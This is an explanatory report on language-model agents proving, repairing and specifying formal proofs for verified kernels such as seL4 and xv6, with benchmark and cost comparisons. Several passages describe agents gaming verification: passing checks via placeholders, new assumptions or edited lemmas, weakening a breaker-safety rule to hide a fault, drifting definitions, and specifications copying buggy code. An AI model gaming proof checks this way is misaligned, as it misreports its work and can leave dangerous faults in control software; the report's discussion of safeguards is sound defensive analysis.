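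Unlike He and colleagues' system, AutoReal-Prover writes a complete proof in one go, without consulting Isabelle along the way. It explains each step in English. To teach it how proof states change, Zhang and colleagues had an existing model write about 200,000 explanations of steps in human-written proofs. They also give AutoReal-Prover the relevant definitions and lemmas with each theorem. In their main example, it receives one definition and one lemma. Finding those two in the whole seL4 library seems to be a large part of the work, since He and colleagues' model often named lemmas that did not exist.

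### Why the scores cannot be compared

The first attempts to prove seL4 theorems with language models date from 2024. Lichen Zhang, Shuai Lu and Nan Duan built a test called Selene, on which GPT-4, given a few examples in its prompt, proved 27% of 340 theorems. Later that year Xiaohan Lin and colleagues published FVEL, a much larger collection. Their model, fine-tuned on thousands of seL4 proofs, proved 88 of FVEL's 1,077 test theorems, or 8%. GPT-4's success rate was about three times as high, but on a different test set.

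Selene's theorems, however, were relatively easy, with proofs of one to five lines. When He and colleagues ran both methods on their own test set, using the newer GPT-4o for Selene, the methods' ranking reversed.

| System | Its own test | Score there | Score on He and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | 340 theorems with short proofs | 27% | 5.6% |
| FVEL | 1,077 theorems, a random sample | 8% | 7.8% |
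| Zhang and colleagues | 660 theorems from theories that the seL4 project lists as important | 52% | No result |
| He and colleagues | About 2,800 theorems, some from parts excluded from training | 77.6% | 77.6% |

Selene's score fell by four-fifths on a different set of theorems, despite the newer model. The gap between 52% and 77.6% is much smaller than that drop, so it does not establish that He and colleagues have the better prover. Zhang and colleagues' theorems may be harder or easier, and their model was given the relevant lemmas but had no search. *PROMISE* (2026) uses another set, of 223 seL4 theorems, and older models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1. A useful comparison would run every system on the same theorems with the same lemmas and time limit, as He and colleagues did for the two older methods.

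### What the tests supply in advance

In all of these tests, the model receives a theorem that people have already proved, definitions that will not change, and a finished library. Someone verifying a new kernel has none of these at the start.

Many of the lemmas in a live project are false. In the toy kernel, an engineer might try to prove that free never puts a page on the list twice before anyone has noticed that the code fails to check ownership. The right response is to stop and fix the code. A test made from finished proofs contains false lemmas only by accident. He and colleagues found counterexamples to 23 of the 241 unsolved theorems mentioned above and treat them as flaws in the test. These theorems probably lost an assumption when they were extracted from the project. In a real project, recognising a false lemma is one of the most valuable things a proof tool can do, because failed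 proofs exposed many of the bugs in seL4's specifications.

The finished library is an even bigger advantage. The proof of cap_swap_valid_objs takes three lines because somebody had already seen the need for a lemma about single writes, stated it correctly and proved it. Experts had divided the whole correctness proof into thousands of such pieces, so thoroughly that nearly 40% of the theorems in Selene's test have one-line proofs. A model that proves most of these pieces has shown it can do the last stage of the work, but the tests do not measure whether it could have found the pieces or the invariants that connect them.

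This limits what the seL4 scores can show about cost, because the published records do not separate the time people spent finding invariants and lemmas from the time they spent writing scripts. The scores also do not show that models are unable to find invariants. Testing that requires tasks for which no proof exists yet.

### Agents built on larger models

The seL4 scores so far come from small models or from general models of 2025 and earlier, so current models may score higher. He and colleagues suggest having a large model plan the proof and use tools on its own, while small models fill in the steps. Two papers from July 2026 indicate how well large models do in that role, although neither tested them on seL4.

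Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, built an agent for Isabelle that builds a proof as a tree. To prove a fact about inserting a number into a sorted tree, for example, the model might choose induction, split the main case by whether the new number is smaller than, equal to or larger than the root, and state an intermediate equation for each. Automatic provers then prove the small steps that remain. After every change, the agent receives the goals remaining at each branch. It can also search the library by describing the lemma it needs, which should help with the most common error in He and colleagues' system, naming lemmas that do not exist.

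With GPT-5.5, the agent proved 89.2% of the verification conditions, which are logical statements generated automatically from a program and its specification. The conditions came from small but intricate programs, such as algorithms and data structures. On a sample of 50 conditions, the agent proved 92%, while an Isabelle agent from Amazon using the same model proved 38%, so the tools made a large difference, as they had with DeepSeek.

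Each successful proof cost an average of $3.90 with GPT-5.5 and, on the sample of 50, $10.60 with Claude Opus 4.8. Xu and colleagues estimate that seL4's proofs would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. They multiply 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals by $12.60, the average cost per problem for a different agent. The higher goal count includes goals that the developers revised or replaced along the way.

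That estimate is close to the cost of human labour. Klein and colleagues' 2014 figures imply a rate of about $140,000 per person-year, so 11 person-years of proof work would cost roughly $1.5 million. At $3.90 per goal, the model would cost much less, about $270,000 to $550,000. Both calculations are rough. The averages leave out the money spent on failed attempts, kernel goals may be harder than goals from small programs, and Sledgehammer could prove many of them without a language model. People would still have to state the goals. But generating proof scripts at this price is plausibly cheaper than paying proof engineers, and model prices may continue to fall.

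Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used a simpler method. They gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, a general programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. If the proof assistant rejected a proof, the agent received the error and tried again, up to 30 times. The main test was Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). An expert may need hours or days to prove one hard Iris lemma. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core parts and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries.

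People have been publishing Iris proofs for about a decade, so the model may have seen many of them in training. Kan and colleagues' other tests only partly address this concern. The agent proved 72 lemmas that had not yet been ported to the Lean version of Iris, although it may have drawn on Rocq proofs of such lemmas. It also proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, of which earlier language-model provers had proved only about one in eight. Those proofs were also public, but this comparison at least uses the same theorems, unlike most of the comparisons for seL4.

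An agent that can edit files can pass a check without proving the original lemma, so Kan and colleagues' software rejects placeholder commands, new assumptions and any change to the lemmas under test. *CAPRI* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for repairing Isabelle proofs, in which a separate program confirms that the model changed only the proof that needed repair.

### A whole kernel in 102 days

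The best evidence about new kernels comes from xv6, a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof of the entire xv6 kernel, which is 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Claude Code agents helped write the proofs and the intermediate specifications. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the Iris-based proof framework.

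The agents had no finished xv6 proof to draw on, so this work goes well beyond proving lemmas from a library. The theorem is about the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer. In any execution, the kernel maintains its invariants, which imply that programs cannot corrupt the kernel and that files survive a power failure. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved what appears on the console for certain commands. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors.

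The xv6 proof covers several things that the seL4 proofs leave out, including the boot code and execution on multiple cores, which can interrupt one another's work at almost any point.

xv6 also goes some way towards answering the worry that a kernel is much harder to verify if the verifiers cannot rearrange its code. Nobody designed xv6 for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little beyond fixing the 11 bugs they found. Agents are apparently willing to grind through awkward code that a human team would have insisted on rewriting.

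If both researchers had worked on nothing else, 102 days would come to about seven person-months. Klein and colleagues' estimate for a new kernel like seL4 was 6 person-years for the proof alone, with the tools already in place. Taken at face value, that is a tenfold reduction, but the two projects differ in several ways:

- The xv6 proof does not cover confidentiality.
- It does not guarantee that the system makes progress, only that whatever it does is allowed.
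- Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who had already worked on a verified file system a decade earlier. They planned the proof in detail, were heavily involved in designing its layers and specifications, and wrote prompts that add up to about three times the length of their paper.

The last difference matters most for cost. The agents seem to have removed most of the work of writing scripts, but left the design to two people with skills that few equipment makers have on staff. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's report on proofs about open-source libraries, so this is not fully independent evidence about Claude. However, the proof is public, and anyone can run the checker on it.

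The finished proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with about 19 for seL4. Part of the difference comes from working at the level of individual machine instructions and the steps within them. But proof length is no longer a good guide to human effort, because the rule that effort rises in proportion to it came from projects in which people wrote the proofs.

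### The seL4 developers' own proofs

There is little sign yet of language models being used in the work on seL4 itself. Proofcraft does not mention AI in its announcements of the two major proofs it finished in the summer of 2026. Part of that work required new techniques rather than repetition of earlier proofs. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit, Proofcraft's Ryan Barry explains that on 64-bit Arm some data can stay in processor registers when the kernel switches from one program to another, which the security proofs had not dealt with before.

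Other speakers at the Summit were enthusiastic about AI, but mostly for the software around the kernel. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, argued that AI is rapidly making formal methods easier to adopt, and promised a demonstration with seL4. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described agents that write models, contracts and code for components running on top of the kernel, with people making design decisions and checking the required properties. None of the abstracts describes a model writing proofs about the kernel. But the Summit was held in early September 2026, the same month Kaashoek and Zeldovich's paper came out, so the programme is weak evidence about what proof engineers are trying now.

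## Porting a verified kernel and keeping its proofs current

Control equipment can stay in service for decades, during which its kernel will need new features and have to run on new processors. Each seL4 theorem covers one exact version of the code, so an edited version is unverified until the proofs check again. Klein and colleagues set up a suite that rechecks all the proofs after every change, and the failures show which parts need redoing.

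### Why a small change can break many proofs

How much they have to redo depends more on invariants than on lines of code. Suppose a kernel has m operations and n invariants. Each operation has to preserve each invariant, so the developers need m × n preservation proofs, as well as refinement proofs that connect each operation's code to its specification. Changes then differ widely in cost:

- A faster version of one operation that behaves exactly as before needs a new refinement proof for that operation only.
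- A new operation needs n preservation proofs, one for each invariant.
- A new invariant needs m preservation proofs, because even operations that nobody has touched must preserve it.
- A changed invariant also needs m preservation proofs, and any other proof that relied on the old version may fail.

Many of these proofs are trivial, but somebody has to deal with the ones that aren't.

Suppose the designers of the toy kernel decide to let two applications share a page. This requires only a small code change, in which own records a set of owners for each page and a new call, share(a, b, p), adds b to the owners of p. But free(a, p) was correct only because each page had a single owner. If a frees a shared page, the page goes back into F while b still owns it, which breaks F ∩ dom(own) = ∅. The developers have to rewrite free so that it returns a page to F only when the last owner gives it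 up, and redo its proofs. They also have to restate integrity, because a may now legitimately write to a page that b owns.

### What changes to seL4 have cost

Klein and colleagues describe four kinds of change that they made to seL4 and had to verify again.

| Change | Effort to design and write | Effort to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call that batches a short sequence of existing calls | 1 day | Under 0.25 pm |
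| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several pm | 1.5–2 py |
| Reply capabilities | Not given (under 5% of the code) | About 1 py |

For local optimisations, the proof work was always small and roughly proportional to the size of the change. In one case the proofs saved work, because knowing the invariants let the team cut a patch from about 20 lines to one. The batched call needed little proof work because it hardly interacted with anything else.

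Adding interrupts and page tables was a much larger change. It required only minor adjustments to the existing invariants but introduced many new ones, which the whole kernel had to preserve.

Reply capabilities took the most work for their size. When one program calls another, the kernel creates a capability that lets the receiver reply once, and deletes it straight after use. Before this feature was added, seL4 created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions. The team now had to prove the same preconditions on many new paths through the code. Some did not hold there, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

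The page-table change modified or added code equal to about half of the Haskell prototype, and re-verification took 32% of the proof time spent up to that point. Reply capabilities involved about a tenth as much code and took 17% of the original proof effort. The percentages have different bases, so the comparison is rough, but reply capabilities clearly took several times as much proof effort per line. This is awkward for DARPA's *PEARLS* programme, which aimed for moderate code changes to need only moderate, automated repairs.

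These are one team's recollections of a few changes, and Klein and colleagues do not offer a general formula. The reply-capability figure may also be too low for the same change today, because the team had finished only the upper refinement when it made the change. The change would now also affect the C proof and the security proofs, on several processors.

On the other hand, one common kind of change disappears. Once the code matches its specification, nobody has to fix implementation bugs in it.

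Keeping the proofs current also delays improvements to the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap*, developers may add a feature to the main version only if they have verified it or it doesn't affect the verified configurations, so some features stay in separate branches for a long time. In 2014, Klein and colleagues' verified message-passing code took 227 processor cycles, while their best unverified version took 188. They could have verified the faster version, but each further gain was small and had to be worth another round of proof.

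The mixed-criticality configuration, which controls how much processor time each program gets, is the largest recent example. McInerney (2024), in *seL4 verification*, says it added about 15% more code, introduced new invariants and affected old ones. One of the new invariants comes from a short loop. The kernel stores a program's time budget as a list of refills, and the first refill must be at least twice W, the worst-case execution time. If the first refill is too small, the kernel merges it with the next one and checks again. When W is 2, the first refill must reach 4. Refills of 1, 1 and 3 merge into 5, which is enough, but refills of 1, 1 and 1 reach only 3 before the list runs out. To prove that the loop always succeeds, the verifiers needed a system-wide invariant that every budget is at least 2W.

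Proofcraft hasn't published how much effort the RISC-V proof of this configuration took, but both a lack of money and the difficulty of the proof delayed the work. In 2022, Proofcraft had funding only for the start of the C proof. A donation from the company XCalibyte later paid for a framework of theorems about the kernel's roughly 500 C functions, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, but the Foundation was still looking for money to finish the proof.

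### New processors and new boards

Porting a kernel to another processor architecture changes what the kernel has to do. Each program uses its own memory addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using page tables that the kernel maintains. Architectures differ in the privilege levels at which software can run and in the format and number of levels of their page tables, so the invariants about page tables have to change too. On the seL4 mailing list, Gernot Heiser (2020) wrote that much of the verification effort goes into virtual memory, and that 64-bit Arm was different enough from 32-bit Arm to be "essentially a new port". He expected IBM's Power architecture to take significantly more work because its page tables are less like the others.

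A port to another board with the same architecture changes much less. Typically the memory addresses, device addresses and interrupt numbers differ. But the existing proofs may still not cover the new configuration, because the verifiers work from C code in which the build system has already filled in such details. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* therefore lists particular boards. For 32-bit Arm, it lists the full set of proofs for the Sabre Lite, but only functional correctness for the IMX8MM-EVK, which also has floating-point support switched on.

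The 64-bit Arm proofs show how long an architecture port can take. Heiser was looking for funding in March 2020 and reported strong demand. By 2022 Proofcraft had money for the invariants but not for the two refinement proofs or the security proofs. In 2024 McInerney reported that the functional correctness proof was complete, crediting Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He expected the integrity proof in early 2025. The confidentiality proof followed in August 2026.

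At least four years passed between the first funded work and the last of these theorems, though some of that time may have been spent waiting for funding. Neither the effort nor the price is public. The port also required some new work, because the security proofs had to deal with data that stays in processor registers between programs.

### What is verified now

The seL4 Foundation's pages give conflicting accounts of the proofs for 64-bit Arm (AArch64). *Verified Configurations* still describes the integrity proof as in progress, but the *Development Roadmap* marked it complete before the confidentiality proof was finished. The later announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, covers functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, so it is the one to rely on. The documentation is also out of date on the mixed-criticality proof for RISC-V, which *seL4 News* reports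 as finished. With those corrections, the status of the proofs is as follows.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm, hosting guest systems | Proved | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm, hosting guest systems | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved, except the fast route for messages | Proved |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, except the fast route for messages | Not listed |
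| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Proved | Not listed |
| 32-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | Upper refinement only | Not listed |

The documentation lists proofs about the binary and system start-up only for 32-bit Arm. None of the configurations covers the hardware that limits which memory a device can access.

No configuration combines the mixed-criticality features with the security proofs, so a manufacturer of substation controllers cannot yet get proved isolation of both memory and processor time. If the manufacturer wants to keep its old software in a virtual machine, the security proofs now cover that arrangement on 64-bit Arm.

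The Foundation schedules its multicore proofs further out, for late 2028. They are for a multikernel, a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. This should let the verifiers reuse much of the single-core proof. In a poster abstract for the seL4 Summit, Guangtao Zhu reports that locking a single shared kernel can add around 50% overhead to critical operations, so a multikernel may also be faster.

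### Savings that need no language model

Proofcraft is separating the parts of the proof that depend on the processor from the parts that do not. In the toy kernel, alloc and free work the same way on any machine, while a call that maps a page into an application's memory depends on the page-table format. The generic proof can assume a few facts about mapping, such as that it never changes F, which must then be proved separately for each architecture. When someone changes alloc, the proof needs only one repair for all architectures. If half the proof were generic, a change that affected all of it on five architectures would need 1 × ½ + 5 × ½ = 3 units of repair instead of 5. By 2024, McInerney's team had split the invariants on the abstract specification and was working on the refinement proofs.

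Porting to a new board can require almost no new proof work. A proof about the toy kernel holds for any number of pages if it never uses the exact number. More generally, if a proof relies only on stated conditions, such as that two memory regions do not overlap, a program can check whether a new board meets them. In 2024, 18 of seL4's 32 configurations were verified, and Proofcraft aimed to raise that to at least 90% and automate the process for new boards. The Foundation's roadmap now lists verification support for all Arm platforms, with the project due to end in the third quarter of 2027. The stated goal is for new boards not to need a verification expert, which would matter more to most equipment makers than a better proof-writing model.

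Better-organised proof scripts also help. In a typical seL4 script, each command acts on whatever goals the previous one left. If a lemma changes, an early command may still run but leave a different goal, and the script then fails several lines later. *Apply2Isar* (2026) describes a tool that replays these scripts, records the goals after each command, and writes them into a structured proof, which fails at the step the change broke.

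Sometimes rethinking the proof saves the most work. Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney is trying to prove that seL4 can stop programs from leaking information through timing, and the work kept breaking existing correctness proofs. Sison reports in an abstract for the seL4 Summit that a new approach to one part of the problem has removed the main cause of the breakages.

### How well models repair proofs

Language models look well suited to proof repair, because they can start from the old proof and the step that failed. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on seL4, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured it on xv6. They adapted their proof to new versions of the xv6 source 26 times and could time 25 of these updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts from a person. The slowest took 12.2 hours. In that update, a new check in the C code changed a specification, and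 most of the kernel's addresses moved.

The median is less impressive than it looks because most of the repair was mechanical. The xv6 theorem is about the compiled kernel, so any edit moves addresses and breaks proofs, even in functions nobody has touched. Proofs about C code would not need this mechanical repair, so the median can't be compared with the two or three days for a small seL4 optimisation. Automating this repair does make proofs about binaries more practical, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human engineers would be willing to fix everything after each recompile.

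Agents did worse when the design had to change. Changing existing specifications and invariants was the slowest part of the project, and agents needed much more supervision to revise old proofs than to write new ones. One agent, told to add the identity of the current processor core throughout the proofs, kept rewriting specifications without settling on a version. Another spent about two days failing to adapt proofs about the disk cache to a more realistic model of memory. After two more agents reviewed its plan in about ten rounds over a few hours, it finished the proofs in roughly two hours. So some of these failures come from how people organise the agents.

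An old proof shows which lemmas matter, but it also carries the old design, and the xv6 agents tended to fall back on that design. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) describes a direct test of whether old proofs help, using GPT-6 Astra on small Python functions. The model succeeded in 14 of 24 trials with the old proof and 10 of 24 without it. The whole difference came from one library, and it disappeared when the researchers gave the model the same background information about that library in both conditions. This was a small test on easy code, but it gives little support to the idea that an old proof makes the task much easier.

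*CAPRI* has the best figures for Isabelle, which come from running GPT-5.6 three times on each of 12 broken proofs under each of several conditions. With a single attempt per run, the model repaired the proof in 22 of 36 runs, or 24 if it was also given Isabelle's error message. Allowing up to four attempts per run, with feedback after each failure, helped much more than the original error message did, raising the total to between 29 and 32.

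Half of the CAPRI tasks were real failures from the projects' history, and the researchers made the other half by deleting working proofs. With several attempts, the model repaired every deleted proof but only 11 to 14 of the 18 real failures. A kernel team would face real failures, so the 60–80% success rate on those is more relevant. None of the proofs came from a kernel, and all came from projects that the researchers maintain.

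The closest parallel to reply capabilities comes from a verified garbage collector, a program that finds and reclaims unused memory. Its original proof relied on the invariant that no older object points to a younger one, which let the collector clear out young objects without searching the old ones (Wang, 2026, *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*). The invariant became false when the developers allowed programs to update existing objects. OpenAI's Codex agent proposed instead that every pointer from an older object to a younger one must appear in a special list, and it helped repair the surrounding proofs. Wang judged this to be the right condition.

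This is encouraging, because finding a new invariant takes the most work in such a change. But Wang did not measure any time savings. A later audit also found the old condition still among the assumptions of one part of the proof. If it had stayed there, the theorem would have excluded exactly the programs the change was meant to support.

Repeated repairs can also change what a project proves. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a model-assisted proof about a two-tank control system. Isabelle accepted each edit, but the definitions and assumptions gradually drifted from the original task. Of 100 named declarations, 84 kept the same formal content. A kernel team that let agents make hundreds of repairs would need to lock the specifications and review every change to them.

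Models can probably take over most small proof repairs, such as those needed after a local optimisation or a new system call that resembles existing ones. But these repairs were never the bulk of the work, since they took the seL4 team days rather than months. In a change like reply capabilities, agents could do much of the repetitive work of re-proving altered invariants across the kernel, while an expert decides what the invariants should be. Klein and colleagues do not report how the person-year was split between these two tasks, so it is unknown how much of it agents would save.

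Architecture ports are harder to judge. An agent moved the whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean with far less supervision than the original proof needed, and the result was about half as long. That suggests models are good at following a finished proof. But the theorem stayed the same in that translation, whereas a new processor changes the page-table invariants and may need new proof techniques. Proofcraft's next job, moving the mixed-criticality proof from RISC-V to 64-bit Arm, would be a good test. The finished RISC-V proof could serve as a guide, and the team has already proved functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality for ordinary seL4 on 64-bit Arm.

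## Writing the specification

The proofs, ports and repairs described so far relied on specifications that people had written or closely supervised. A proof assistant only checks that code meets its specification, so it accepts code with a dangerous fault if the specification doesn't rule that fault out. Cheaper proofs don't solve this problem, and a model that writes both the specification and the proof can make it worse.

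### A breaker rule with a missing mode

Suppose the control room can order a substation controller to close its breaker, which puts power on the line. The controller has three modes. In remote mode the control room is in charge, in local mode an operator at the panel is, and in maintenance mode a crew may be working on the line. The control room's command should therefore close the breaker only in remote mode.

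The engineer who writes the formal rule is thinking about conflicts between the control room and the panel. Let pos be the breaker's position before the command and pos′ its position afterwards. The engineer writes:

Rule A: if mode = local and pos = open, then pos′ = open.

The programmer has also forgotten maintenance mode. The code ignores the command in local mode and closes the breaker in every other mode. The proof has two cases. In local mode, the breaker stays open, as rule A requires. In any other mode, rule A's condition is false, so there is nothing to prove. The proof assistant therefore accepts code that will put power on a line while a crew is working on it.

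A better rule states when the breaker may close, instead of when it may not:

Rule B: if pos = open and pos′ = closed, then mode = remote.

The proof now gets stuck in maintenance mode, where the code closes the breaker and leaves the unprovable goal "maintenance = remote". Rule B also covers any mode added later.

Mistakes like this are common in real control systems. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 control-system incidents and found that the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them and design and implementation in only 15%, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. A proof that code matches its specification mainly addresses the smaller group. The sample is small and old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reused the incident analysis from its 1995 edition, and control systems have since come to rely more on software,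 so implementation errors may now cause a larger share of incidents.

### What a failed proof reveals

The seL4 specifications took seven person-months to draft, but correcting them probably took much longer. Klein and colleagues report that the upper refinement proof forced roughly 500 changes, about 300 to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. Half of the changes were to fix bugs. If each change took even one working day, together they would add up to more than two person-years.

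Some of the bugs were subtle, such as a side effect in the middle of an operation that broke an invariant, or an assumption that was too strong. A surprisingly large number were simple typos, even though the team had tested the executable specification fairly well. The later proof of the C code led to another 78 changes in the specifications. Of these, 34 added limits that users of the kernel needed to know about, such as the largest allowed identifier for an address space.

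A failed proof can mean that the code is wrong, the specification is wrong, or the proof needs another lemma, and somebody has to find out which. For the breaker, the stuck goal under rule B leads an engineer directly to the forgotten mode.

A model directed only at finishing the proof can do so more easily by adding the assumption "mode ≠ maintenance" to rule B, which lets the same code pass. Because there are three modes, the weakened rule is logically equivalent to rule A, so the project is back to the rule it started with and has lost the evidence of the fault.

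Banning changes to the specification would prevent this, but a ban only makes sense once the specification is right. The seL4 team could not have finished under one, because so many of its failed proofs came from mistakes in the specifications. It is more practical to have the model propose a change and show the case that made the proof fail, then have a person approve or reject the change.

### Specifications that copy the code

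Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether models write faithful specifications when the code may be wrong. They gave three models the English requirements for 500 programming-contest problems, along with human-written C programs. The models did not know whether a program was correct, and 903 of the 1,403 programs were wrong. An automatic verifier then checked each program against the model's specification, which a wrong program should fail if the specification is faithful.

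Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. GPT-5.5 did so for 26% and the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini for 25%. Many of the other specifications had syntax errors, misstated the requirement or were too complicated to classify.

The most dangerous outcome is a wrong program that passes verification, which happened in 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7%. In 111 of those cases the specification repeated the program's error, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the error. A copied error is harder for a reviewer to spot than a weak specification, because the specification looks complete and matches the code in every detail.

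Specifications that copy the code are also easier to verify. One correct program counts the cells in a diamond pattern with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1, while the English requirement builds each diamond by adding a ring of cells to the previous one. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it reused the formula as the specification, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a step-by-step definition closer to the English, and the verifier could not prove that this definition matched the formula. Across all the correct programs, specifications passed 23% of the time when the models were given only the code, and 18% when they were also given the requirement. A company that chose its tools by the share of proofs that pass would therefore favour specifications that repeat whatever the code does.

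Repairing specifications in response to the verifier's messages helped, but unevenly. Wang and colleagues used a second model to determine when to stop, so repair could end with a specification that the program failed. This change and an initial step in which the model analysed the requirement alone together raised the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification from 25% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repair and then got worse. Later rounds may have moved some of its specifications towards the faulty code.

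These results probably understate what current models can do, because the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. The classification is also approximate, since it relied on test cases and agreed only moderately with human judgement. But the incentive to copy the code doesn't depend on the model, and it applies to any maker that asks for a specification of software it already sells.

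### Specifications for a kernel

*OSVBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the main test of whether models can write kernel specifications, is based on Hyperkernel, a research kernel designed so that an automatic solver can do the proofs. Its 245 tasks cover 49 system calls, with five versions of the code for each, most containing deliberate bugs. The model receives an English description of the call, the C code, definitions of the kernel's data and five worked examples, and must write a precise rule for when the call is allowed and how it changes the kernel's state. A rule counts as correct if the verifier reaches the same verdicts with it as with the reference rule on a set of correct and faulty kernels.

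In 2025, the best of 12 models got 55.1% right with worked examples, and the models tested without them got none right. *BODHI* (Chang and Li, 2026) reported 74.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with the same examples, and 96.7% with a 519-line guide added to the prompt.

The guide contains information that the model had no good way to infer. For instance, ordinary page tables on x86 processors store a shifted page number, while Hyperkernel's tables for device memory access store a byte address. Without the guide, Opus used the shifted page number for both.

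Chang and Li wrote the guide after studying the reference specifications for all 49 calls. They left complete solutions out of it, but a team with a new kernel has no reference specifications to study. For such a team, 74.7% is the better estimate, and even that assumes experts have written five good examples. The guide could still be worth writing for a kernel that already has a specification and keeps gaining new calls.

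Buggy code misled Opus here too. Without the guide, it got 80% of the tasks right when the C code was correct and between 61% and 72% when the code contained bugs, depending on the type of bug. With the guide, the gap almost disappeared. Clear information about what a rule should contain seems to keep a model from copying the code's errors.

One of Chang and Li's examples shows how hard these rules are to review by eye. In Hyperkernel, a program waiting for a message can name the only sender it will accept. Opus wrote that the program has named nobody or the current sender. Chang and Li call this a logic error and give the correct rule as "if the program has named a sender, it is the current one". The two formulas are logically equivalent, so something else must have made the task fail.

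OSVBench also leaves out the hardest decisions. It supplies the kernel's overall properties, such as the rule that each process's count of its children must match the number of processes that list it as their parent. It also supplies correct English descriptions, which people chose as the best of several drafts. The model's job is therefore closer to translation than to design. Translation may be most of the work of writing a kernel's specification, and every product built on the kernel can share that specification. A control device also needs its own rules, which engineers have to get from documents about the plant.

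### The incubator study

Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, tried this step at Collins Aerospace with DARPA funding. Their test case was the Isolette, an infant incubator whose controller switches a heater on and off and sounds an alarm. The requirements take up 37 pages of a 147-page PDF and include tables and figures. The team set out to turn them into contracts, which are formal statements of what each component may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs.

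In the baseline run, the team gave the requirement files to OpenAI's Codex agent, which worked for more than 33 minutes and processed about 19 million tokens (word fragments) of input without finishing a single block of contracts. Tahat and colleagues blame the failure on the model's limited training on the contract language, GUMBO, and on its tendency to fall back on an older modelling language.

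They then gave the agent reusable instructions, which they call meta-rules. One converts any sentence of the form "If X, then the output shall be Y" into a contract case that assumes X and guarantees Y. Under another, the agent adds a variable that stores the previous output whenever the English sentence depends on it, as in "shall not be changed".

The heater needs both. Let T be the temperature, and let L and U be the limits of the desired range:

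- if T < L, the heater is on;
- if T > U, the heater is off;
- if L ≤ T ≤ U, the heater stays as it was.

An agent cannot express the last case without introducing a memory variable. If it drops the case, the contract allows the heater to do anything within the desired range, which is the same kind of gap as the missing maintenance mode.

To find a meta-rule, the team started from a "golden example", a requirement whose contract had already passed verification. They extracted a candidate rule from it and tried the rule on a small sample of other requirements. They kept the rule if enough of the resulting contracts passed within a fixed budget, and otherwise revised it with human help.

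With the meta-rules, the agent produced more than 40 contracts in 25 minutes, using about 4.9 million input tokens. In a second experiment, the agent repaired the controller's application code until the code met the contracts. This took under 20 minutes, and people gave only high-level approval.

This is good evidence that a short set of instructions can teach a model an obscure contract language, but weak evidence about new devices, because the worked example came from the Isolette, which was also the test. The two runs also used different models, GPT-5.1 Max before the meta-rules and GPT-5.2 Max after, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model.

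The requirements were probably easier than most because they came from a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook on managing requirements, and plant documents are seldom written as teaching examples. Tahat and colleagues nevertheless consider the documentation representative of industry. They report how many contracts passed verification, but not how many an independent engineer would judge faithful to the English. Their next test, on a case from the company DornerWorks, should be more informative.

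*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a related pipeline. Before translating a requirement, a language model determines whether it can be checked against the available model of the system. In three scenarios involving physical equipment, language models reliably filtered out the uncheckable requirements. An equipment maker needs a list of these requirements as much as the formal rules, because it shows what the proof will leave out.

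### Drafting rules and deciding what they should be

Many researchers expect models to make specifications much cheaper, and the case for this is stronger than the low scores above suggest. Human experts also make many mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications, and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Three AI agents wrote arguably valid specifications for 87% to 98.8% of the problems, although the agents themselves judged validity, with only some inspection by the researchers.

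Low scores can also reflect the difficulty of the proofs used for marking. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested specifications by having a model prove that they accept correct outputs, then checking that they reject wrong ones. The best model's specifications passed for 28% of the problems. But specifications written and cross-checked by experts passed the proof step only 30% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of how far models lag behind people.

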